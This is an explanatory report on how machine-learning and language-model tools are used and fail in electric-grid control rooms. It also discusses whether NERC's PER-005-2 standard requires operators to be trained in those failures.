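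The figure was the same in 2008, when PJM cited 30 hours over a three-year certification period as a reason PER-005-1 didn't need its own simulation rule. Over three years, PER-005-1 would have required 96 hours of emergency training, although the two totals measure different things and an emergency drill could presumably have counted towards both.

The certificate hours are also a requirement for an individual's credential, while the 32 hours were something employers had to provide. NERC sets the certificate hours in a programme manual, outside the reliability standards, and may have changed them since 2023.

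## Machine-learning tools in control rooms and how they fail

Most machine learning that grid companies already use in operations produces forecasts. Tools that recommend actions or answer operators' questions in ordinary language are mostly still in trials or laboratories.

### Forecasts in use

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's demand, uses two machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, individually and in total. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, customers such as cryptocurrency mines that use a lot of power and can cut back quickly. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), both tools update every hour and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. The main forecast averages the results of seven models, and a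 neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT put the tools on a web platform for analysing market problems, so they may not be on the displays operators watch.

ERCOT also forecasts total demand from past weather, economic projections and demand patterns. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the Regional Entity Texas RE, lists that forecast among the real operational uses of AI. The best evidence of wide interest in wind and solar forecasting is older and comes from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. In late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRE surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* lists renewable energy forecasting among five uses that the working group selected for their maturity and interest to the industry. The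 survey is too old to show how far language models have spread.

Even regulators do not fully know which AI tools companies use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. The commission already knew of tools that predict outages and electricity use, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Its list of risks included invented output, configuration errors and "functional brittleness".

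### Trials and abandoned projects

California ISO, which balances supply and demand for 80% of California and part of Nevada, is the main US example of a language-model trial in grid operations. Smart Energy International reported in *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (July 2025) that the trial would begin with outage management, the scheduling and tracking of equipment that is out of service. The vendor, OATI, held sessions with more than 200 California ISO staff, then trained its tool, Genie, on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. GovTech reported that the trial should be in place by early 2026, with California ISO setting the criteria for success.

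In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the developers play down the risk by saying the tool is "not really doing predictions". Avoiding predictions removes one source of error, but a summary that omits an outage can mislead an operator as badly as a poor forecast can.

PJM has been unusually open about projects that didn't work out. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast the power flowing between PJM and its neighbours. It did very well on some connections, but PJM ended the project because nobody had time to maintain it. Another model read outage tickets to find new equipment about to go live. The text needed so much preparation, much of it specific to each company, that PJM left the job to people. A chatbot that searched PJM's public manuals did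 better. After several months of testing, PJM judged that it was imperfect but could save a lot of staff time.

PJM also studied a tool to help operators decide which customers to disconnect. During a derecho (a long-lived windstorm) in 2022, PJM ordered American Electric Power to disconnect customers before another failure could start a cascade. PJM's usual tools consider one possible failure and one limit at a time, but this event had 16 transmission outages, 10 significant possible further failures, and several limits at risk at once. The new method calculates how much load to cut to relieve all the limits together, and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. It passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it.

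PJM, a grid operator of the type called a regional transmission organisation (RTO), was still gathering ideas for applying AI when it held a summit on the subject in October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). That same month, Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A utility that can't do this would struggle to explain a bad recommendation to its own trainers.

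### Laboratory work on screening and recommendations

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), is developing a language-model assistant for control rooms called eGridGPT. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines language models with a digital twin, a running simulation of the grid on which the software can test an action. A related prototype sorts alarms. Its sample screens in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) show a short diagnosis followed by a yes-or-no question, such as whether to change generators' output because frequency is falling. The operator still decides, but the screen offers one remedy to accept or reject.

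The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) leads the grid part of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that connects the computers, data and researchers of all 17 national laboratories. In February 2026, PNNL announced plans for a national AI platform that would support operators in real time (PNNL, 2026). The developers intend to train it on control data, past grid emergencies and stress tests, and then have grid operators try it. In July, PNNL announced a separate partnership with Amazon Web Services to test operator-support tools in its own control room (PNNL, 2026).

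The Genesis work also aims to speed up contingency analysis. Medeiros Coad (2026), in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*, explains that a large storm may take out several components together, which requires more complex analysis than the loss of one. A grid with 10,000 lines and generators has 10,000 single failures to check but about 50 million pairs. A learned model could estimate which pairs look dangerous so that the conventional program needs to calculate only those. ERCOT likewise limits the scope of some real-time studies because they take too long, and hopes that machine learning could widen it. However, if the learned model ranks a dangerous pair too low, the conventional program won't calculate it and the operator's screen won't show the danger.

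Some projects with similar names have little to do with control rooms. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a $14.2 million model for planning how to connect new customers. ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in December 2026 in *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), also concerns planning new connections. These tools would matter to System Operators' training only if a company moved them into real-time use.

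### How often a warning is right

Even a tool that works as its builders intended makes mistakes. In March 2026, Dziho presented a small teaching model to show that how often a tool's warnings are wrong depends heavily on how rare the problem is. Texas RE states that it isn't developing, deploying or operating any such tool.

The model sorts grid nodes, the points where lines and equipment connect, into normal ones and ones at risk of a voltage problem. Dziho used a conventional power flow calculation to label each node in a published dataset for a 180-node local distribution network. The model then learned to predict those labels from facts such as a node's position and its local demand. Across the 45 nodes in the results, it missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk and falsely flagged 2 of the 24 normal ones.

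The model therefore gave 18 warnings, of which 16 (89%) were right, and caught 76% of the at-risk nodes. Dziho's slides mislabel the 89% as the "false alarm rate" and the 76% as the "missed event rate", and these labels are worth correcting before anyone uses the figures in a class. The actual false alarm rate was 2 out of 24, about 8%, and the model missed 24% of the at-risk nodes.

Nearly half the nodes in this test were at risk, which would be extraordinary on a working grid. Suppose instead that the share at risk is r, the model catches a share c of those, and it falsely flags a share f of the normal ones. The share of warnings that are right is then

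rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

With r at 1%, and c and f as in the demonstration, the answer is about 8%. The same calculation for a grid with 10,000 nodes looks like this:

| | Demonstration, 45 nodes | 10,000 nodes, 1% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 16 | 76 |
| At risk and missed | 5 | 24 |
| Normal but flagged | 2 | 825 |
| Normal and not flagged | 22 | 9,075 |
| Warnings that are right | 89% | 8% |
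| All labels that are right | 84% | 92% |

The model's overall accuracy goes up even though most of its warnings are now false, because almost all nodes are normal and the model labels most of those correctly. A program that never gave a warning would score 99%. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore close to useless to an operator deciding whether to act on an alarm.

The 8% is a rough figure because the test was small. With one false alarm instead of two among the 24 normal nodes, it would be about 16%, and with three it would be about 6%. A company could also raise the score at which the model warns, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. Dziho lists other limits, including that the data came from one snapshot of the network with no equipment failures. The test therefore can't show how well the model would work after a line trips, when an operator would most want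 the warning.

### A program that fails visibly

The state estimator can fail in a way that operators can see. It starts with a guess at the grid's voltages and repeatedly adjusts the guess to fit the readings better, until the adjustments become negligible. Sometimes they never do, and the program reports that it failed to converge on a solution. The operator then knows that contingency analysis no longer has an up-to-date model of the grid.

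Engineers can also test a solution that the estimator does find. If the meters are about as accurate as they should be, the total misfit J(x) should be near the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. With 1,000 readings and 400 unknowns, J(x) should be about 600. A result of 900 would strongly suggest a bad reading or an error in the network model.

A learned model usually has no built-in check that its inputs resemble its training data. The repeated fitting happens during training, perhaps months before operators use the model. In the control room, the software only runs the latest inputs through a fixed series of calculations, which produce a number even when the inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can add a separate check, but someone has to build it, decide how different is too different, and choose what the operator sees.

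A state estimator can converge on a wrong answer, and the misfit test doesn't catch every error. But operators can learn to recognise at least one clear sign that the estimator has failed, while most of the machine-learning failures described below leave the screen looking normal.

### Conditions outside the training data

Decision trees show why a model may fail on an unfamiliar day. A tree sorts past cases into groups using questions such as whether the temperature was below freezing, then forecasts the average of the group that matches today's conditions. Because an average can't be higher than the highest number in its group, a single tree can't forecast more demand than the highest figure in its records, however cold it gets. Six of the seven models that ERCOT averages are decision trees or methods usually built from them. This limit matters little when forecasting a battery's charge,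 which can't go above full, but it could matter for large customers whose demand keeps growing.

Texas had such a day in February 2021. Kroposki gives the state's typical winter peak as 57 gigawatts and the actual peak that winter as 69. A tree whose training data covered only typical winters could not have forecast anything close to 69. The operator would have seen an ordinary curve levelling off near the old record, with no error message and no sign of a problem until actual demand rose past the forecast.

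The change can also be slow. During the COVID-19 restrictions, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, so models trained on earlier demand from offices and factories became less accurate. Walter and colleagues call this model degradation, and point out that it's hard to tell when it has become bad enough to switch to a backup or retrain the model. An operator might notice that the forecast was too high every day, whereas a healthy forecast would be too high on some days and too low on others.

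### Confidence figures

One of the prototype screens in Kroposki's slides shows a forecast rise in demand with a "95% probability". Such a figure is normally based on past cases. If the developers have tested it well, about 95 of every 100 similar predictions came true, but the operator cannot assume the same accuracy on a day unlike those in the test.

Some models become more confident as conditions become stranger. Logistic regression, one of the methods in a price-checking tool that ERCOT is developing, adds up its inputs into a score s and converts the score into a probability:

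p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. Suppose a model of this kind predicts equipment trouble from temperature, and the hottest day in its training data scored 3. A much hotter day might score 6, and the model would then predict trouble with near certainty at a temperature for which it has no examples.

Averaging several models doesn't fully prevent bad forecasts. Disagreement among ERCOT's seven models is a useful warning, but operators can't see it if they are shown only the average. The models may also agree and all be wrong, since they were trained on similar records. ERCOT hopes that explainable AI, a group of methods for showing which inputs influenced a result, will make operators more willing to trust these tools. An explanation could expose a model that relies on something absurd, but it could also give sensible-looking reasons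 for a forecast far outside the range of the model's training data.

### Stale or wrong inputs

Even a good model can give a wrong answer if a sensor freezes, a weather feed stops or someone enters the wrong rating for a line. Some software keeps using the last value it received, so the forecast shows the current time even though some of the data behind it is hours old. An operator might notice that the forecast hasn't changed although the weather has, or that one substation has reported the same reading all morning.

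Most of the pricing errors ERCOT investigated in its market software came from faulty data fed into the program that dispatches generators, and some could remain undetected for more than six months. That program isn't a learned model, so the problem isn't unique to machine learning. ERCOT was relying on fixed rules to find the errors and is developing the learned price-checking tool to find them faster. The state estimator has some protection from bad data because many readings overlap, so a bad meter's reading will conflict with those nearby. A learned model has that protection only if its developers build it in.

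### Changes after retraining

The usual remedy for an outdated model is to retrain it on newer data. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid keeps changing. Retraining can improve a model on average but make it worse in some situations, and the display may look the same as before.

Retraining can also invalidate what operators have learned about the tool. Suppose a forecast has always been 300 megawatts too low on winter evenings, and experienced operators add 300 out of habit. If the developers retrain the model and remove the error, operators who aren't told will keep adding 300, and their estimates will be 300 megawatts too high. They couldn't tell why from the screen unless the company displayed the model's version and told them what had changed.

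Attackers can also exploit retraining. Walter and colleagues warn of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data to make a model less accurate.

### Invented text

Language models generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. PNNL explains that this is why they hallucinate, producing statements that read well but are false. An operator who asks about a procedure might get a correctly formatted answer with the right title and sensible steps, but a time limit of 30 minutes instead of the actual 15. The operator can't spot the error from the answer alone, so the only reliable check is to open the procedure.

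Giving the model a library of approved documents reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the model can retrieve the wrong passage. If a library held both versions of PER-005, an assistant asked about the current rules might give the old 32-hour minimum and quote a real sentence from PER-005-1 in support.

Developers are trying to make language models more reliable by combining them with explicit knowledge or simulation. The Amazon tools that PNNL is testing combine learned patterns with explicit knowledge of a subject, which for the grid includes physics. eGridGPT uses a digital twin to simulate the grid. A simulation can show that a proposed switching action would overload a line, but not that the assistant has misquoted a company's rule about who must approve the action.

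### Loss of the tool

Sometimes the tool stops working because a server fails, a network link goes down, or the company withdraws a model that has become unreliable. This is the easiest failure to recognise if the display goes blank, but one of the harder ones if the last result stays on the screen.

According to Kroposki's slides, NERC's critical infrastructure protection rules currently allow no cloud service for this work, so the laboratory is designing its assistant to run on a company's own machines, or even a laptop. Such a tool would keep working without an internet connection, but not through a fault in the control centre's own computers.

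When a tool fails, the operator has to do its share of the work as well. That share may be small on a quiet afternoon, but losing an alarm assistant during a storm leaves the operator to work through a flood of alarms unaided. Kroposki puts such a flood at 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

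## Three answers on whether training in tool failure is required

Suppose a Balancing Authority gives its operators a machine-learning wind forecast, and they use it to decide how much generation to hold in reserve. The company's task list includes "maintain operating reserve". Its trainers teach every operator where the forecast appears and how often it updates, but not what can make it wrong, such as ice on turbine blades or stalled weather feeds. One January night the forecast is 900 megawatts too high, and the operators hold too little reserve. Has the company violated PER-005-2?

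One answer is yes, because the standard already requires companies to teach operators what they need to know for their tasks. Another is that the training is optional in practice, because nobody could prove a breach. Others would say that a training standard built on task lists is the wrong way to protect the grid from faulty software. FERC, NERC and various companies supplied most of the material for these arguments in disputes from 2010 and 2014. Those disputes weren't about machine learning, so applying the material to advisory tools is a matter of interpretation.

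### The case that the duty already exists

Whether training in tool failure is required depends largely on what the undefined phrase "systematic approach" in R1 includes. NERC's guidelines include an analysis of the skills and knowledge each task needs, but they aren't binding, so on their own they are weak evidence that R1 requires this analysis.

NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014) provides stronger support. To justify dropping the 32-hour minimum in PER-005-1, NERC told FERC that R1 "obligates" companies to list all the real-time reliability-related tasks their operators perform, analyse the skills and knowledge those tasks need, and design the training from that analysis. The word "all" isn't in R1. A company that treated the analysis as optional, or left out tasks that plainly affect reliability, would undercut the reason NERC gave for removing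 the hours.

FERC's most useful finding for this argument is in paragraph 34 of Order 742, which approved PER-005-1 in 2010. PER-002-0 had explicitly required continuing training. PER-005-1 dropped that wording, and FERC asked whether the requirement still applied. NERC replied that continual training was a fundamental part of any systematic approach to training, and most companies that commented agreed. KCP&L, a utility, thought operators needed continuing training only for non-routine tasks.

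FERC didn't adopt that limit. It found that any systematic approach to training would entail continual training "to refresh system operators' knowledge" and to cover new tasks relevant to operating the grid. NERC quoted the finding in its 2014 petition and described continual training as an enforceable requirement, so the finding carried over to PER-005-2.

FERC treated Reliability Coordinator staff's knowledge of their area the same way. PER-004-1 had required them to have a comprehensive understanding of the area, and an extensive understanding of the companies in it and how those companies operate. PER-005-1 dropped this wording. ITC, MidAmerican and SPP commented that a duty the standard no longer stated would be difficult to enforce. FERC nevertheless accepted NERC's explanation that the new Requirements captured the old ones, and called them enforceable. A company can therefore have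 an enforceable duty to teach something the standard doesn't mention.

Neither FERC nor NERC extended these findings to advisory tools in those documents, but doing so is a fairly natural reading of the text. An operator can't monitor limits competently without knowing that contingency analysis has no up-to-date model when the state estimator fails to converge, even if they can navigate the display well. An operator who sets reserves from a wind forecast likewise needs to know when to distrust the forecast. Cassiadoro and colleagues also called for such training, but as a condition for adopting new tools, not as an interpretation of PER-005-2.

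On this view, the Balancing Authority in the example violated R1 because it taught operators the display but not the knowledge that the task depends on. An auditor who agreed could classify this as a high-severity violation, one level below the most serious, which is the rating the standard's severity table gives for failing to use a systematic approach.

The main weakness is that FERC was preserving old duties in 2010, and a duty to train operators in tool failure would be new. Earlier standards had explicitly required both continual training and knowledge of the Reliability Coordinator's area, and FERC wanted to ensure that NERC's new wording didn't let companies avoid either requirement. FERC's descriptions of those earlier standards include no duty to teach how software fails. A company could also reasonably argue that the drafters had a decade to include the 2003 blackout task force's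 recommendation on abnormal automation activity and left it out.

Paragraph 34 also sets no standard for how thorough the training must be. A single slide warning that the forecast may be wrong would technically refresh an operator's knowledge but would be almost useless on the January night. The part of the finding about new tasks applies only if a new tool creates one, which companies can dispute.

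### The case that the duty is optional in practice

Whatever R1 implies, an auditor needs evidence of a breach. The Balancing Authority's training records only have to show who attended, the course title and the date. An entry reading "Wind forecasting tool, 14 March" looks the same whether the instructor spent an hour on how the forecast fails or never raised the subject.

Auditors also read a sample of the training materials, but they compare it with the company's own task list. Slides showing operators where to find the wind forecast are enough to support the task "maintain operating reserve." To fault the slides, an auditor would have to decide what operators should know about wind forecasts, which the standard doesn't specify.

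R1 does not specify which tools an operator must understand or how many of their faults, which creates a problem of fairness as well as evidence. FERC's criteria for a reliability standard, which NERC cites in its petition, include a clear and objective measure of compliance so that enforcement is consistent. If one auditor expected training on stale weather data and another also expected operators to know how the model behaves outside its training data, two companies with identical programmes could get different results.

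Several companies made this kind of objection in 2010. MidAmerican and NV Energy argued that even continual training needed explicit language to be enforceable, although NV Energy accepted that it was inherent in the method. Wisconsin Electric went further and objected to FERC's statement that a systematic approach would assess the education, experience and medical requirements candidates must meet before entering a training programme. It said such a list would become a de facto compliance checklist outside the standard, and asked FERC to approve PER-005-1 without "additional, unstated requirements". FERC replied that it wasn't imposing any particular training method, but confirmed that companies must consider each operator's individual needs.

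A company today could reuse Wisconsin Electric's objection, with little rewording, in an argument about advisory tools. It could also borrow from the ISO/RTO Council, a group of grid operators, which supported leaving "systematic approach to training" in lower case, and so undefined, because that gave companies flexibility in how they complied. Both were arguing about the training method in general, so using their arguments against a duty to teach tool failure again extends what they said.

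NERC's advice on training operators for AI is in a white paper, which doesn't go through the approval process that makes a standard binding. A company that ignores the advice doesn't break any rule, and an auditor can't cite the paper as a Requirement. The standard has a section for official interpretations, which could in principle have connected R1 to particular kinds of software, but in the 2014 text that section says only "None".

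Advice can still become binding if a company adopts it, because part 1.3 of R1 requires each company to deliver training according to its own programme. If the Balancing Authority copied a session on forecast failures from the white paper into its programme and then cancelled it for lack of time, it would breach part 1.3, whereas a company that had never included the session would not. A cautious compliance department therefore has a reason to keep useful sessions out of the formal programme and run them informally, so that they are easier to drop in a busy year.

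The sceptics are right that the duty is hard to prove in a routine audit, but that doesn't make it optional. In Order 742, FERC considered the objection that unstated duties are unenforceable three times, about knowledge of the area, continual training and competent trainers, and each time it found the duty enforceable. NERC or a Regional Entity can also investigate after a serious event, outside the audit schedule. Investigators would start from the bad forecast and ask what the operators knew about it, so the slides that satisfied an auditor would be much weaker evidence of compliance.

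NERC's petition also points to a duty that an auditor could check without a list of tools. NERC told FERC that under R6, which covers certain generator dispatchers and requires no task list, companies must be able to show that they assessed training needs, trained people based on that assessment and evaluated the training. If this duty applies to dispatchers' training, it must also apply to that of System Operators, whose Requirement is stricter.

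An auditor could therefore ask the Balancing Authority where it assessed the wind forecast. If nobody had considered whether operators needed to learn how the forecast fails, the company would have trouble showing that its approach was systematic. If the trainers had considered this, decided that a short briefing was enough and written down their reasons, the auditor would have little to object to. At most, the present text probably requires a company to work out whether its operators need training in a tool's failures. It leaves the company wide freedom over the answer, so a careless company could satisfy the standard with a paragraph of reasons.

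### The case against using a training standard

In April 2014, while FERC was considering PER-005-2, PJM objected to the standard's whole approach in comments to FERC, though it didn't ask FERC to reject the standard. PJM argued that training the right people was a straightforward requirement, that a "prescriptive, broad-brush Reliability Standard" was a poor way to achieve it, and that accrediting whole training programmes would be more appropriate.

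According to FERC's summary of the comments, PJM asked it to confirm that an industry-run accreditation programme, with parameters that FERC oversaw, could be an acceptable way to comply. Accreditation would have moved the emphasis from individual records to the training programme and the company's own checks that it works.

PJM was talking about training in general, and FERC's summary of its comments doesn't mention software. But PJM's argument arguably suits advisory tools better than the tasks it had in mind. An auditor checking the Balancing Authority's records looks for a particular operator's dated check sheet for "maintain operating reserve". An accreditor could ask how the trainers learn that the developers have changed the forecasting model, who decides whether the change matters to operators, and how soon the operators hear about it. A company with good answers would be able to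 handle new tools as well as current ones, without a standard having to name them.

FERC allowed accredited programmes only if they also met every requirement of PER-005-2. To replace those requirements, PJM would have needed a revised or new standard and would have had to show that its approach met the Federal Power Act's tests for reliability standards. In practice this gave companies little reason to seek accreditation, because it would have added a cost without removing any paperwork. If PJM had earned accreditation with an excellent programme but failed to verify one operator's ability to perform one listed task, it would still have been in breach of R3.

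PJM lacked its peers' support on accreditation, though FERC never said accreditation was a bad idea. Seven other grid operators, including California ISO and ERCOT, filed joint comments supporting approval of the standard. They thought its training scope was reasonable and liked that it required simulation for some companies without specifying the type.

The two methods can be combined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear power plants to use a systems approach to training, and it gives its staff guidance for reviewing the plants' training programmes. NERC could similarly keep the task lists and train auditors to examine how a company decides what belongs on them. That would address part of PJM's complaint without a new standard, although the auditors would need to understand both training and forecasting software.

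Another objection to relying on PER-005-2 is that the people who build the tools should solve the problem. A better display would show operators many of the failures they would otherwise have to learn to spot. If the screen gave the age of the oldest weather reading behind a forecast, an operator wouldn't need to remember a lesson about frozen feeds. If developers updated a model four times a year at a company with 40 operators, trainers would have to give 160 individual briefings a year, whereas a notice on the screen could reach everyone at the start of their next shift. Operators also have to remember their training until they need it, perhaps years later and at three in the morning.

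Speed is another reason to look beyond the standard. PER-005-2 took effect almost three and a half years after informal work on it began. If the drafters had listed the software tools of 2013, the list would have been outdated by the time companies had to train to it, and it wouldn't have included language models. NERC can update a white paper without an industry ballot or FERC's approval. It can also write advice for companies that use a particular kind of tool without burdening the many that don't.

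NERC has distinguished between training that people should have and training that a standard should require. During the work on PER-005-2, one of its committees examined whether the standard should cover staff who maintain EMS applications. It concluded that these staff should receive training, but that records of past grid events didn't show a need to make it mandatory. FERC accepted the decision and told NERC to reassess it if later events suggested otherwise. Someone who opposes mandatory training in tool failure could ask for the same kind of evidence, such as real disturbances in which operators trusted a bad recommendation because they hadn't been trained to question it.

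That test means waiting for the disturbances to happen. The grid industry relied on voluntary training advice before the August 2003 blackout, and operators in Ohio still weren't ready for it. NERC's white paper has the same weakness as that earlier advice, which is that the companies most likely to act on it already take training seriously.

Better design can't remove the need for training either. As Dziho's teaching model illustrates, most warnings about a rare problem can be false even when the tool works as intended, and an operator has to know that to respond sensibly. A display that shows old weather data in red helps only if the operator knows what to do next, which may be to estimate the wind without the forecast. Good design can make the training shorter and easier to remember, and companies should want both good design and training. PER-005-2 can't require good design, because it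 applies to training and imposes no duties on software developers.

### New York's audit

The clearest recent action by a regulator was the New York Public Service Commission's order that utilities list their uses of AI, though it didn't involve PER-005-2. The first inventories are due in mid-November 2026. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported the regulators' view that growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

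Besides the inventory, the order requires utilities to disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will judge against what it calls "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", according to Utility Dive. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says utilities must also report twice a year, and calls the move one of the first of its kind in the country. A report every six months would pick up a new forecasting tool much sooner than a yearly task-list review, because a company can leave up to 23 months between reviews.

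The order defines AI systems broadly, as machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The wind forecast in the example would certainly qualify. Read literally, the definition might also cover contingency analysis, which predicts what will happen if a line fails, so the inventories could mix decades-old grid software with recent language models. Companies that read the definition differently will produce inventories that are hard to compare.

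The audit may also miss the operators with the widest authority. NYISO, New York's grid operator, issues instructions that local control centres carry out. In 2010 FERC named Consolidated Edison, National Grid and the Long Island Power Authority among the companies running such centres. Their staff come under R2 of PER-005-2 if they can act independently. An order addressed to utilities will probably reveal more about tools at these local centres than at NYISO. The early public examples also aren't very close to real-time operation. Consolidated Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems before they affect customers.

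The audit offers some support for all three positions. Those who think the duty already exists can argue that a company can hardly assess its operators' training needs without knowing which AI tools it uses, so the inventory should be easy to produce. Sceptics can reply that the commission had to ask, which shows how little the existing rules reveal. Those who prefer other instruments can point out that the commission chose governance frameworks as its benchmark. The policies that utilities must disclose could include plans for training operators, and if the commission found those plans inadequate, it would be judging the content of training more directly than a NERC auditor normally does. It might also be able to act on that judgement, because the Federal Power Act specifically allows New York to set rules that make its own grid more reliable than NERC's standards require, as long as they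 don't reduce reliability elsewhere.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about law, and only FERC, NERC or a court could settle it. Much of the rest depends on facts that someone could collect.

The most useful evidence would be what companies already do. Suppose NERC reviewed the task analyses and training materials of 30 companies whose operators use machine-learning forecasts. If most of the companies taught operators how the forecasts fail, the claim that a systematic approach to training naturally leads to such instruction would look sound, and a new rule would add little. If only three did, and the other 27 had passed their audits, it would be hard to argue that PER-005-2 requires this training in practice.

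A second unknown is how auditors and enforcement staff respond to an incomplete analysis. A penalty against a company that had ignored a tool its operators used every day would weaken the sceptics' case more than any argument about paragraph 34. Even without a penalty, a written recommendation about a company's forecasting tool would probably lead it to change its training, whether or not the auditor could have proved a violation.

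The argument for better design holds if operators who have learned a tool's weaknesses are no better at overriding it when it's wrong. Companies should then spend the training money on displays and automatic checks. If those operators are much better, leaving the training optional means that operators who go without it will miss more of the tool's errors. The argument for accreditation depends on whether reviewers of whole programmes notice missing subjects more often than auditors who work from task lists. PJM's proposal assumed that they would, and the grid industry could test this by having both groups examine the same programmes.

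The parties would also have to agree on what the operator's task is. Before the Balancing Authority bought its forecast, its operators might have estimated the coming wind from weather reports and recent output. Now they check a model's forecast. If that is still the same task, the company doesn't need to change its task list. If it's a new or modified task, the company has six months under R3 to verify that every operator assigned to the task can do it.

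## Task lists when a tool takes over part of a task

The wording of a company's task list determines whether checking a model's output counts as the old task or a new one. The usual methods for writing a task list come from the nuclear industry and describe a job as people do it now. They suit a stable job, but they can leave out tasks that operators will need to do again when a tool fails.

### How a company builds the list

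PER-005-2 cites three handbooks that the Department of Energy wrote mainly for nuclear facilities. The fullest is the *Training Program Handbook* (1994), which the department reaffirmed in 2014. *Alternative systematic approaches to training* offers other techniques intended for any type of facility. *Table-Top Needs Analysis* (1997) helps trainers work out whether a problem calls for training. The department cancelled it in February 2016, five months before PER-005-2 took effect. The standard doesn't cite the department's *Table-Top Job Analysis* (1994), which deals directly with the step that produces a task list.

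Under the 1994 training handbook's method, job analysts first read procedures, equipment manuals, incident reports and studies of similar jobs, and watch people work. They then divide the job into duty areas, such as a reactor's emergency cooling system, and each area into tasks, such as starting a cooling pump. A few experienced workers and supervisors check that the draft list includes every task people perform, describes each one accurately and contains nothing outside the job.

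The trainers next send out a questionnaire asking workers to rate each task for importance, difficulty and frequency. On a typical five-point scale, a frequency of 5 means more than once a week and 1 means less than once a year. They average the scores, look into large differences between workers' and supervisors' scores, and use cut-offs to sort the tasks into three groups. "Train" tasks need formal instruction, "overtrain" tasks also need periodic practice, and "no train" tasks can be learned on the job. Importance and difficulty normally count for more than frequency, but each organisation sets its own cut-offs.

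A tool can distort these scores. Suppose a company requires periodic practice for any task that averages at least 4 for importance and 3.5 for difficulty. Its operators rate "relieve an overloaded line" 4.6 for importance and 4.1 for difficulty, so the task qualifies. The company then installs a tool that works out the remedy, and in the next survey the difficulty score falls to 2.3. The task no longer qualifies, although it's as hard as ever without the tool. The company could avoid this by asking operators for two difficulty scores, one with the tool and one without.

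In the handbook's method, the table that links tasks to training materials has a separate section for tasks that don't need formal training. PER-005-2 requires only the list of reliability-related tasks. If a company uses its ratings to decide what goes on that list, a task that scores too low disappears from the main document an auditor reads.

For each task selected for training, analysts record the starting conditions, the essential steps, the standard of acceptable performance, and the knowledge and skills needed. A good task statement summarizes the first three in one sentence that gives a condition, an action and a standard.

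### The operating-limit example

The operating-limit example in PER-005-2's guidelines, which had already appeared in NERC's *PER-005-1 Reference Document* (2007), has a condition, an action and a standard. The condition is a limit violation, and the action is to "implement the correct procedure for the circumstances". The standard is that loading returns to within normal limits, which a supervisor can confirm by reading a number.

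The example has no deadline, even though NERC's first suggested question for writing a performance standard is how quickly the operator must do the task. An operator who took three hours to relieve a dangerous overload would satisfy the wording. A company that borrows the statement should add a time limit, and the rest of this example assumes 30 minutes.

Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts is carrying 1,080. The procedure is to lower the output of one power plant and raise another's by the same amount. Because power spreads over several paths, each 100 megawatts shifted between the plants takes only 40 megawatts off the line. The operator therefore has to shift

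80 / 0.40 = 200 megawatts

and make sure that the shift doesn't overload something else.

The company now installs a tool that recommends the remedy. On most days it proposes the right shift. One morning a nearby line is out for maintenance, but the tool's data still shows it in service. With that line out, each 100 megawatts shifted takes only 25 off the overloaded line. The tool recommends the usual 200 megawatts, and its screen looks no different, but that shift would bring the flow down only to 1,030. The operator needs to shift 320 to clear the overload.

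### Three ways to write the entry

The company could leave the entry alone, reword it around the tool, or split it.

| Version | Entry on the task list | What training materials must support | What R3 requires the company to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Given a limit violation, implement the correct procedure to bring loading within limits | Choosing and carrying out a procedure | That the operator can restore loading, by whatever means |
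| Reworded | Given a recommendation from the tool, review and approve it | Reading and approving recommendations | That the operator can process a recommendation |
| Split | (a) Given a recommendation, confirm that it will work before acting on it; (b) given a faulty recommendation, identify the fault and stop relying on the tool; (c) given a violation and no usable recommendation, choose and carry out the remedy within 30 minutes | Supervising the tool, recognising its errors and working without it | All three abilities |

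Leaving the entry unchanged is the cheapest choice, and the entry still describes the result the grid needs. The company can argue that the task is the same, so operators who passed a check years ago don't need another. But the entry's condition doesn't specify whether the tool is working. A recruit could pass by accepting a correct recommendation from the tool. The company would then record that the recruit can relieve an overload, even though nobody has tested whether the recruit can do it without the tool.

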